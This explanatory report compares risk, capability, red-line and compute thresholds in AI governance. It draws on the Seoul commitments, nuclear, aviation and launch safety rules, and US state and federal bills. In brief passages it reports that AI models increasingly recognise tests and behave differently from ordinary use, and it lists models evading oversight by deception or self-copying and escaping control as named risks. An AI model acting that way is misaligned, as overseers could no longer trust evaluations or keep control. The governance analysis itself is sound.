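# Risk Thresholds for Advanced AI Systems, and How They Differ from Capability Thresholds, Red Lines and Training-Compute Thresholds

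## What is a threshold in AI governance, and what kinds are there?

A threshold in AI governance is a point, set in advance, beyond which an AI system needs more scrutiny or stronger protection, or must not exist. Governments write thresholds into laws, and AI companies write them into safety frameworks, documents in which they state what they will do as their models become more capable. These thresholds apply to advanced AI, meaning highly capable models or systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the models behind chatbots and coding agents.

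AI governance mainly uses four kinds of threshold. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm, while a capability threshold concerns what a model can do. A red line marks something unacceptable regardless of precautions. A training-compute threshold is set on the amount of computation used to train a model. Companies, officials and researchers often use these names interchangeably, so a few basic terms need defining first.

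### Risk, mitigation and evaluation

In safety work, risk is the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, contrast the definitions in two international standards. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes gains as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, counts only harm, and Ziosi and colleagues prioritise this definition. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, also restrict risk to harm, and consider benefits only when deciding how much risk to accept. They include harm to individuals, groups and society, but not dangers to the company itself, such as lawsuits.

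A mitigation is any measure that lowers the probability or severity of harm. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, limit who may use them, monitor for misuse, and guard the model's weights (the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy). Ziosi and colleagues exclude measures that only transfer a risk, as insurance does, or accept it, because these do not reduce the harm. Risk managers call the risk before mitigations "inherent" and the risk that remains after them "residual", and it matters a good deal which of the two a threshold refers to.

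A model evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes several forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that yields a score. In red-teaming, testers look for weaknesses and ways around the safeguards, and they can adapt their attacks to the system. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with the model's help with how well others do it with, say, only an internet connection. The difference is the model's uplift. A test that finds no serious flaw is weaker evidence than it looks, because a red team with little time or access can easily miss one.

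### The three parts of a threshold

Every threshold has a quantity that somebody measures, a level of that quantity, and a consequence that follows when the measurement reaches that level. Koessler and colleagues describe an example from the European Union's AI Act. The quantity is training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, and the level is 10²⁵ FLOP. Above that level, the law classes a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk". The consequence is that the provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model against attack.

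A threshold needs all three parts to be usable. A company that promises to act "if a model becomes dangerous" has specified a consequence but not the level that triggers it. A test score is only a measurement if nobody is required to act on it.

In practice, the level is often poorly defined. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyberattack thresholds of leading AI companies and finds that many rely on undefined words such as "meaningful", "material" and "significant". Magic, one of the companies compared, set a more exact level. One part of its threshold is a model that cuts an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold, either for finding software flaws unknown to the maker or for breaking critical infrastructure. Evaluators could still disagree about how to measure that reduction.

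Published definitions of "threshold" differ mainly in the consequence they attach to crossing one. Some include only additional mitigations. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses a wider definition, taken from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which thresholds are values that trigger "a response, action, or escalation". The wider definition fits actual use better, because crossing a compute threshold may lead only to closer scrutiny, while crossing a red line should lead to a halt that no additional mitigation can lift.

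Setting thresholds in advance is meant to limit people's discretion somewhat. Koessler and colleagues observe that once companies have a risk estimate, they have strong incentives to argue that the estimated risk is acceptable.

### The four kinds

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave 166 experts the same set of definitions before asking for their views. The table gives the survey's definitions of the four kinds of threshold, with the two footnotes in which the researchers acknowledge that the terminology is not settled.

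| Kind of threshold | Defined in terms of | Footnote |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | "the probability and severity of harm" | None |
| Capability threshold | "model capabilities and adequate mitigations" | No universally accepted definition. Some practitioners mean a pairing of capabilities with mitigations; the term could also refer to capabilities alone, with mitigations as the response. |
| Red line | "unacceptable model capabilities regardless of mitigations" | No universally accepted definition or conception. |
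| Training-compute threshold | "the computational resources used to train a model" | None |

A town beside a river could have all four. Suppose the council decides that the yearly chance of a flood forcing a hundred families from their homes must stay below one in 200. This is a risk threshold, which specifies a harm, its size and its maximum probability. To check whether the town meets it, someone has to estimate how often the river will rise, whether the banks will hold and who lives where.

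The council might instead rule that wherever the river can rise four metres, the town must have a flood wall. Now the rule concerns what the river can do, and engineers can study that without working out how many families would lose their homes. It is a capability threshold. Under the survey's definition the wall is part of the threshold; under the other reading the threshold is the four metres alone and the wall is what the town does about it. If the council adds that nobody may live where the river can rise eight metres, however high the wall, it has drawn a red line. The quantity is still the height of the water, but no amount of building work will satisfy the rule. (Some authors stretch the term further: Bengio and colleagues describe red lines that concern impacts or types of use as well as capabilities.)

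Training compute is like rainfall upstream of a river. Rainfall is cheap to measure, and the measurement is available before the river rises. But many storms cause no flooding, so it is sensible to respond to heavy rain by checking the river. In the same way, crossing a compute threshold should prompt a closer look at the model.

Koessler and colleagues describe the same chain for AI. Training compute is a proxy for capabilities, and capabilities are a proxy for risk. Compute is the easiest to measure, but risk is what people ultimately care about. Each step loses information. A model that could help with a cyberattack poses more risk if many capable attackers want to use it and less if the defences are good, just as four metres of water does no harm in an empty valley. They conclude that the kinds cannot replace one another. Compute works as an early filter, and capabilities work as the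 main trigger for added safety measures. Risk would be the ideal basis for decisions if anyone could estimate it reliably.

AI models are harder to measure than a river in one respect. A gauge on a bridge gives the same reading whoever is watching, but Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly recognise when a task is a test and behave differently than they would in ordinary use.

### Where the vocabulary came from

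Some of the terms were already in use in 2023, when NIST recommended that organisations define "risk tolerances" and Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks based on model capabilities. Thresholds became the subject of an international effort at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024.

Two documents from the 2024 AI Seoul Summit contain commitments about thresholds. In one, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*, ministers from 27 countries and a European Union representative agreed to help identify thresholds at which the risks of an AI system "would be severe without appropriate mitigations". Their two examples of such risks were that a model might meaningfully help non-state actors develop or obtain chemical or biological weapons, and that it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.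 The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

A day earlier, 16 companies had made their own voluntary promises, recorded in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as firms from Canada, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", to monitor how close its models came to those thresholds, and to explain how it had chosen the thresholds. If no mitigation could keep the risks below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

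A closing note in AGORA's text allows the companies to define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, implemented safeguards, deployment contexts or other relevant factors, provided that it is possible to assess whether a model has breached them. One company could therefore define its threshold as a number of deaths and another as a list of hacking skills, and both would comply. The Commitments also do not clearly separate inherent risk from residual risk. One paragraph defines the threshold as the point at which a risk would be intolerable without mitigation, but two paragraphs later the companies promise to proceed only if residual risk, the risk that remains after mitigation, stays below that same threshold. This ambiguity is an early form of the later dispute over whether mitigations belong inside a capability threshold.

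The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* used even looser language, announcing that countries had agreed to develop "shared risk thresholds", although the ministers had not used the phrase "risk thresholds".

The OECD used the phrase just as broadly in its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, which ran from 26 July to 1 October 2024, including a three-week extension. Anyone could log in and answer six open-ended questions, one of which was about "AI risk thresholds based on compute power", a contradiction in terms under the definitions in the table. Forty-five people took part. The publication they recommended most often, with 11 mentions, was the paper by Koessler and colleagues, which distinguishes kinds of threshold by what they measure.

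The expert survey ran at the same time, from mid-September to mid-October 2024. Schuett and colleagues invited 379 people, of whom 166 responded to at least some of the survey's 98 statements. By then the organisers had defined each kind of threshold separately, and respondents broadly agreed that each kind should serve its own purpose.

The OECD presented the survey on 7 February 2025 at an AI Action Summit side event that it organised with the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Speakers included people from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU AI Office and the OECD's own Nuclear Energy Agency, according to the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025). Several participants said it was difficult to translate a risk threshold into a capability threshold. Others stressed that "how safe is safe enough?" is a question of values, and that a precise-looking probability can conceal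 this. The OECD's account of the discussion, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, went further than the survey's two footnotes. It acknowledged that none of the terms in its table of thresholds had a universally accepted definition, and that there could be many more types, including some unrelated to a model's properties.

The proposals ministers hoped for have not led to a common standard. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues found no single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026), the companies' thresholds are often impossible to compare or audit, so a firm can release a model faster or more widely than its rivals while claiming to honour similar commitments. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) describes existing definitions as still largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

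### Tolerance, appetite, tier and acceptance criterion

The same documents use four more terms. Schuett and colleagues note that some scholars see real differences between them, while others treat them as mostly synonymous.

The term "risk tolerance" causes the most confusion. Koessler and colleagues treat it as another name for a risk threshold, citing NIST's usage. Bengio and colleagues define a tolerance as the level of risk that a person or organisation is willing to take on, and a threshold as a limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable risks and triggers specific actions. On this second usage, a company can have a tolerance without writing down a threshold, or write down a threshold without stating its tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 10% for stating its risk tolerance in numbers, although the developer's framework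 defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The developer had used those figures to sort capabilities into classes, but had never said how probable such a harm could be before it became unacceptable.

"Risk appetite" is a business term. Koessler and colleagues report that the limits a company places on risks to itself are sometimes called its risk appetite.

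A risk tier is a range of risk levels, and thresholds are the boundaries between tiers, so two thresholds create three tiers. In Meta's framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, the company may release a model in the moderate tier with suitable mitigations, may not release one in the high tier, and stops development of one in the critical tier.

A "risk acceptance criterion", the broadest of the four terms, is any rule for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues count risk thresholds and capability thresholds as two types. A regulator could also accept a risk because it is as low as reasonably practicable, because the operator uses the best available technology, or because the people affected have consented. Koessler and colleagues exclude compute thresholds because compute is too rough a proxy for deciding whether a risky activity may go ahead. As they read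 the literature, some authors equate risk thresholds with acceptance criteria, some reserve "threshold" for numerical criteria, and most never make the relationship clear. Ziosi and colleagues find that the acceptance criteria used in advanced AI are mostly capability thresholds.

A rule's label is a poor guide to its content. OpenAI's 2023 framework used the term "risk thresholds" for limits that Koessler and colleagues classify as capability thresholds. They also reject other scholars' use of the term for the boundaries between the EU AI Act's risk categories. Meta uses the term for limits based on outcomes, such as the automated takeover of a well-defended corporate network, but the Meta cyber limits that Jackson and colleagues reproduce do not state how likely the outcome must be.

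## What is a risk threshold, and how do other industries set one?

A complete risk threshold has a severity, a period and a maximum probability. Its general form is:

P(harm of at least severity S within period T) ≤ p

A risk threshold sets a maximum probability, p, that harm of severity S or worse will happen during a period T. If S is 100 deaths, T is one year and p is one in 100,000, an operator must keep the yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 or more people at or below one in 100,000.

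Without all three values, nobody can check whether an operator complies. The AI developer that defined severe harm but gave no probability left out p. The period is just as necessary, because if the chance of an accident is one in 100,000 per year, a plant that runs for 60 years has about a one in 1,700 chance of the accident during its life. Aviation regulators state probabilities per flight hour, nuclear regulators per year and space regulators per launch, so their figures cannot be compared directly.

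### Why regulators set several limits

A simpler rule would cap the expected value, which is the sum of each probability multiplied by its severity, but very different dangers can have the same expected value. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of 1,000 deaths and a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of one death both come to 0.001 expected deaths a year.

Regulators have reasons to treat a possible one-death accident differently from a possible 1,000-death accident, even when the expected number of deaths is the same. An accident that kills 1,000 people can also overwhelm hospitals and make a region uninhabitable, and a count of deaths leaves out those losses. A cap on total expected deaths also lets an operator trade one danger for the other. A site with both could eliminate the one-death accident, double the chance of the 1,000-death accident, and report the same total as before.

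Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), holds that the worse an accident could be, the rarer it should be. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, the guidance ONR's inspectors use, contains separate limits for different sizes of accident. Koessler and colleagues describe the same approach for AI, in which a threshold consists of several levels of severity, each paired with a probability.

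In a well-known example from aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts failures in large aircraft by the severity of their effects and sets a lower maximum probability for each more severe class. The table gives the limits from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its current guidance to manufacturers.

| Class of failure | Typical effect on people | Highest average probability per flight hour |
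|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | about 10⁻³ |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ |

The last figure, one in a billion, applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, not to the overall chance that an airliner crashes in a given hour. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the objective for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed only a hundredth of that. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours, a single failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 6% chance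 of ever causing an accident, but 100 of them would cause about six accidents.

The FAA does not let manufacturers rely on these numbers alone. It also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and it generally does not accept a calculation as sufficient proof that a catastrophic failure is improbable enough, because the inputs are too uncertain. For some evacuation equipment, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead of a probability, because cabin evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine how likely the relevant failures are. AI regulators may well need to do the same when they cannot estimate a probability.

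### F/N diagrams and the ALARP scheme

A regulator can join many pairs of severity and probability into a limit line on an F/N diagram. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Both scales are usually logarithmic, so that one chart can show both common small accidents and very rare large ones. An analyst draws the curve for an installation, which passes if its curve stays below the limit everywhere.

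Suppose a site could have a small accident that kills 10 people about once in 10,000 years, and a large one that kills 500 about once in a million years. Let F be the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. For N up to 10, both accidents count, so F is roughly 10⁻⁴. For N from 11 to 500, only the large accident counts, so F drops to 10⁻⁶. For N above 500, F is zero.

The regulator makes a value judgement when it chooses the slope of the limit. If accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, F multiplied by N stays the same along the line, and large accidents get no special weight. If they must be a hundred times rarer, the regulator has decided that 1,000 people dying together is worse than 1,000 people dying separately.

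British regulators use two limits. Above the upper limit a risk is unacceptable, and below the lower limit it is broadly acceptable. Between them, a risk is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. This means the operator has taken every precaution except those whose cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk removed.

For accidents at a nuclear site, ONR sets an upper limit of 10⁻⁴ a year (one in 10,000) on the risk of death to any one person off the site, and a lower limit of 10⁻⁶ (one in a million). These limits cover the whole site, so an operator cannot comply by splitting it into many small facilities. For accidents that kill 100 or more people, the limits are 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷ a year. The imaginary site above has a frequency of 10⁻⁶ a year for such accidents, which is in the middle region, so its operator has to show that no further precaution is reasonably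 practicable.

Calling these figures "limits" is somewhat misleading, because ONR treats them as approximate guidelines with no legal status. The binding duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, under which, as ONR explains in its guidance on ALARP, operators must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Below the lower limit, inspectors may stop asking for improvements, but the operator must still make any that are reasonably practicable.

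The upper limit is not absolute either. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a draft for consultation, would allow an existing plant that exceeds the limit to keep operating if nothing reasonably practicable would reduce the risk in the short term and the operator has a clear plan for the longer term. Otherwise, inspectors should consider shutting it down. An AI company that adopted the 10⁻⁴ figure without the accompanying legal duty would copy only a small part of the British system.

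ONR is revising the scheme. Its July 2026 consultation paper (ONR, 2026) proposed renaming the "numerical targets" as "risk indicators", and the lower limit, until now a "basic safety objective", as a "regulatory focus level". The new names are meant to show that the figures guide inspectors' attention and are not goals for operators. The draft keeps the probabilities of death given above but relaxes several limits on radiation dose, including a fivefold increase in the lower level for people off the site. ONR may make further changes, because it intends to update the framework after a government expert panel reports on how much nuclear risk is tolerable. ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) presents the revision as part of its response to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which had called for guidance that revises the tolerability of risk.

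### How three rocket-launch limits became one

The FAA sets its risk threshold for commercial rocket launches as an expected number of casualties among the public. Until 2016, it had three limits for expendable rockets, each of 30 expected casualties per million launches: one for debris, one for toxic releases and one for distant blast effects. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced them with a single limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴ expected casualties per launch, or 100 per million launches, for the three hazards combined.

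The nominal total rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, but an operator can now use the whole allowance on one hazard. A launch with 80 in a million from debris and almost nothing from the other two hazards would have failed the old test but passes the new one. The FAA also decided to express the limit to one significant figure, so anything up to 149 in a million rounds down to 1 × 10⁻⁴ and passes.

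ACTA, a company that had built a tool for analysing uncertainty in launch risk, objected that this effectively set the limit 50% above Air Force and NASA practice. The FAA answered that nobody can estimate launch risk precisely enough for the difference to matter. Even for the Delta II, which had failed nine times in 227 launches, estimates of the failure probability for one mission ranged from less than 2% to more than 4%, depending on which of several valid methods the analyst used. The FAA had a point about precision, but rounding could equally have made the limit stricter. ACTA suggested a limit of 9 × 10⁻⁵, which would have allowed no risk above 95 in a million, but the FAA rejected it because it still implied too much precision.

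The level came from other agencies. The FAA had based its original limits on the Air Force's figure of 30 in a million. After more than 5,000 launches under that figure, the Air Force concluded in 2010 that it could move to 100 in a million for the combined hazards without harming public safety. NASA adopted the same figure that year, and the FAA followed. Blue Origin, a rocket company, asked for 1,000 in a million, noting that government launch ranges had sometimes granted waivers for risks that high. The FAA refused because there had been too few casualty-free launches at risks above 100 in a million to justify it.

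An expected value can hide how risk is spread among people, so the FAA also limits the risk to any one member of the public to one in a million, either per hazard or per mission depending on the vehicle. It later proposed another test based on the casualties expected if a failure occurs, so that a low probability of failure would not be enough to pass. The main measure is still the expected number of casualties, which is how eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, the current US launch rule, defines collective risk.

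### What an AI threshold would have to specify

Anyone who writes a risk threshold for AI has to make several choices before picking a number. Koessler and colleagues discuss which harms to include, over what period and territory, what counts as causing them, and whether to limit the total risk or only the increase.

Deaths are the usual measure of harm because they are easy to define and count. ONR uses 100 deaths partly as a stand-in for environmental damage and clean-up costs. This works tolerably for a reactor because the same release of radiation causes all three. A cyberattack might cost billions and kill nobody, so an AI threshold would need either separate limits for different harms or a common scale. A common scale would require assigning a monetary value to a life.

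The period over which to measure risk is harder to choose for AI than for aircraft. A passenger's exposure ends when the plane lands, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, the risk lasts as long as anyone keeps a copy. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells inspectors not to accept a short spell of high risk merely because it averages out over a longer period. The same caution would make sense for the first weeks after a model's release, before its developer has seen how people misuse it.

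ONR's limit for accidents with 100 or more deaths counts only deaths among the UK population, over 100 years, so it excludes deaths in France from drifting fallout. A national AI regulator might draw a similar boundary, but it would then ignore most of the people a widely used model could harm.

The most contentious choice is which harms to count as caused by the activity. The FAA does not count the risk from a spacecraft that stops working in orbit and later falls to Earth, because the law lets it license only deliberate re-entries. ACTA complained that the calculation neglected this danger, and the FAA agreed that it did not regulate it. An AI company faces many similar cases. Its model might help someone who chose to commit a crime, a thief might steal a copy and remove the safeguards, or a rival might respond to its release by rushing out a more dangerous model. Counting all of these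 would make the company answerable for decisions it cannot control, but excluding them all would leave out most of the misuse people fear.

The remaining choice is between total and marginal risk. Marginal risk is the increase in risk that a model causes over a stated baseline, a concept that Koessler and colleagues take from Kapoor and colleagues (2024). Under one marginal threshold that Koessler and colleagues give as an example, the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

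Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack is 2% without a company's new model and 2.1% with it. The total risk with the model is 2.1%, and the marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points. If the limit on total risk were 1%, the company would be in breach even if it withheld the model. A limit on marginal risk seems fairer because it covers only what the company can change.

But the result depends on the baseline. A company could compare its model with a world without AI, with the world on a fixed date, or with a world that already includes its rivals' latest models. The last is the most convenient for the company, but it allows risk to accumulate. If ten companies in turn each add 0.1 percentage points, the yearly chance of attack rises from 2% to 3%, even though every company has complied with a limit of 0.1 percentage points. A fixed date would reveal the increase, but it would penalise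 any company that arrives after the others have used up the allowance. Nuclear regulators hardly have this problem, because if a reactor is never built, no other reactor releases the radiation it would have released, whereas dangerous advice that one AI model refuses to give may be available from another.

### Three ways to choose the level

Koessler and colleagues describe three ways to decide how much risk is acceptable. None of them avoids value judgements.

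One way to set a threshold is to look at revealed preferences, the risks that people already accept in practice. The British framework does this in part. According to ONR, it is based on actual industrial information, so operators should compare it with realistic rather than pessimistic estimates of risk. The weakness of this method is that it assumes people ought to accept the risks they already tolerate. A miner may have taken a dangerous job because there was no other, and a family may live beside a chemical plant because the rent is low. Whether people consent to a risk also matters. The British framework's upper limit for workers is one in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit of one in 10,000 for the public. People who never use an AI model but could die in an attack planned with its help are more like the public than the workers.

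Another way is to copy a threshold from a different industry, as the FAA did with the Air Force's launch limit. The two were closely matched, because the Air Force was launching the same kinds of rocket and had already done so thousands of times. No industry is that similar to AI, and the ones that could be copied have different thresholds. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year and only just meets the objective of one accident in 10 million hours has about a 3 × 10⁻⁴ chance of an accident each year. ONR's upper limit for accidents at a nuclear site that kill 100 or more people is 30 times lower. The choice of industry therefore largely determines the threshold. Copying that threshold also means assuming that AI's benefits, and the people who bear its risks, are comparable to that industry's.

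In a cost-benefit analysis, an analyst estimates the harms and benefits of an activity, puts them on a common scale, and accepts the risk if the benefits are larger. The same method can show how much to spend on reducing a risk. Suppose a safety system would cut the yearly chance of a 100-death accident from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶. It would prevent 0.0009 expected deaths a year, or 0.036 over 40 years. If the analyst values a life at £2 million, the system is worth about £72,000. Under the British requirement of gross disproportion, the operator might have to install it even if it cost several times that much.

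Each step of a cost-benefit analysis involves a contestable choice, such as what value to put on a life or whether a death in 40 years counts as much as one tomorrow. Adding up gains and losses also ignores who gets them, so a large profit for shareholders could outweigh deaths among people who receive nothing. ONR accepts cost-benefit analysis as support for a safety argument, but does not allow it to be the whole argument or to undermine established good practice. The same limits seem right for AI, where estimates of the benefits vary at least as much as estimates of the harm.

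### The case for risk thresholds, and the general-purpose objection

Koessler and colleagues argue that companies should set risk thresholds despite these difficulties because risk is what society cares about. People care whether a model makes a pandemic more likely, rather than how well it scores on a virology test. A company would bear only a small part of the harm from a pandemic, but a limit on harm to society makes its managers consider the rest.

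They also argue that a common measure helps companies spend their safety budgets consistently. There is no obvious way to compare a threshold for knowledge of pathogens with one for hacking skill. If both come with estimates of harm, a company can see whether it is spending heavily on an unlikely danger while neglecting a more likely one. A limit on harm also lets developers choose how to meet it, so they can replace a mitigation when a better one appears. A rule that prescribes particular safeguards could lock in measures designed when researchers understood the systems poorly.

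Setting the threshold before estimating the risk also makes it harder for managers to call whatever estimate they get acceptable, although they can still influence the estimate. ONR warns its inspectors that an operator may refine a calculation until the result falls just under the target, which "does not make an unsafe situation safe".

These arguments support having a goal more strongly than they support testing each model against it. Comparing two dangers on one scale only helps if the estimates are reasonably good. Partly for that reason, Koessler and colleagues would for now use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds.

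Another objection, which would apply even if the estimates were good, is that an advanced AI model has too many consequences for its developer to answer for. A reactor generates power and an airliner carries passengers, so engineers can list most of the ways either might kill someone. An advanced AI model is a general-purpose technology that people use to write software, draft contracts, plan experiments and much else. On this view, holding its developer to a limit on all the resulting harm would be as odd as holding an electricity company to a limit on every crime committed using its power.

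Koessler and colleagues reply that a threshold need not cover everything that follows from a model's release. They focus on risks to public safety and security, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the acquisition of biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. They think such risks could stem largely from a small number of high-stakes decisions by a few companies about what to develop and deploy, and a company can be held responsible for decisions of that kind.

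This is a good reply for sudden disasters that a company can name in advance. It is weaker for harms that build up gradually across millions of ordinary uses, because a threshold with a narrow scope would leave them out. It also leaves open which causes of a disaster count. Even with a list of three or four disasters, a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether to count an attack by a criminal with a stolen and modified copy of the model towards the limit. The estimated risk might be many times higher if they do.

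## Has anyone set a risk threshold for AI?

No government or leading AI company appears to have published a complete risk threshold for AI. Several have published part of one by stating how many deaths or how much financial damage counts as a catastrophe, but they don't state how probable the catastrophe may be before somebody has to act.

### State laws in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to companies that train models with more than a certain amount of compute, and places its heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a model, or use of it, will materially contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident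 must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

This definition gives a precise severity, but it has no time period and uses "foreseeable and material" in place of a probability. Suppose a developer's analysts put the yearly chance of such an incident at one in 5,000. The wording doesn't settle whether that risk is material. The company could reasonably say it isn't, while a British nuclear inspector would notice that it is 20 times the upper limit for accidents that kill 100 or more people.

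The threshold also applies only to a "single incident". If a model helped 1,000 unconnected thieves steal $2 million each, the total loss would be $2 billion, but no one theft would come near the threshold.

SB 53 sets a more exact baseline for the marginal risk from information than most discussions of AI risk do. It excludes the risk from information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model (the law's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A developer can therefore defend itself by showing that a textbook contains similar information, but not by showing that a rival's chatbot provides it.

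The law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies mitigations. The developer must also consider its risk assessments when it decides whether to release a model, but the law sets no level of risk at which it must decide against release. The figure of 50 people therefore determines which dangers a developer must write about. This is consistent with the legislature's declared intent "to create more transparency".

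The severity figure changed during drafting. An earlier version of the bill set it at more than 100 people, according to a summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's RAISE Act began with a similar test of "critical harm", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes as 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the New York bill also required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

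New York then dropped both tests. The governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amended act has the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's. Neither version of the act set a numerical probability, but the change probably widened the law considerably. A "probable" consequence ordinarily means one that is more likely than not, whereas a 1% risk can be both foreseeable and material.

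### The federal FRONTIER Act

The July 2026 version of the *FRONTIER Act*, a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House, copies California's severity figures almost word for word. It adds cyber weapons to the list and makes clear that a fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

The July text goes further than the state laws by defining what risk would be acceptable. Mitigation is adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, "taking into consideration the probability and magnitude" of both. This is a risk acceptance criterion, but it sets no maximum probability. The tolerable probability rises with the model's expected benefits. If the worst plausible accident would cost $100 billion, then on a simple comparison of expected dollars, a model with $20 billion in expected benefits would pass as long as the chance of the accident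 was below 20%. A model with $200 million in expected benefits would pass only if the chance was below 0.2%.

The bill also uses the phrase "risk thresholds", but to refer to capability thresholds. A large developer's framework must identify the "risk thresholds" it uses to assess whether a model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk".

Under the July bill, independent verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would judge whether the largest developers had reached acceptable mitigation. An organisation could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to fall short. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day and emergency orders against "imminent" catastrophic risk. The bill defines "imminent" as present or impending, again without giving a number.

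Representative Lori Trahan has since published a revised version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as the least prescriptive of three serious bills before Congress, with no binding federal safety standards. A rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, would require models to meet government standards and would let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. If Congress passed it, officials would have to decide how much danger is unacceptable, which the other texts do not address.

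### What companies call severe

OpenAI is the developer mentioned earlier that defined severe harm without giving a probability. xAI's published definition also lacks one. The table lists the figures from both companies' 2025 frameworks alongside the laws.

| Text | Deaths or injuries | Money | How probable the harm may be |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Over $1 billion in property damage | "Foreseeable and material" |
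| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Over $1 billion in property damage | Benefits must outweigh the risk |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | No figure |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths | Over $1 billion in damage | No figure |

The levels of severity differ widely. A cyberattack that destroyed $20 billion of property could count as a catastrophe under California law but fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A company may have good reasons to plan for the worst cases, but its safety framework and legal duties would then cover different events.

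xAI's figures cover harm from weapons of mass destruction and from cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that they set no tolerance for loss of control. Even for hacking, the severity figure led to little. Jackson and colleagues found that xAI relied on a "basic refusal policy" against cyber misuse and had thresholds only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

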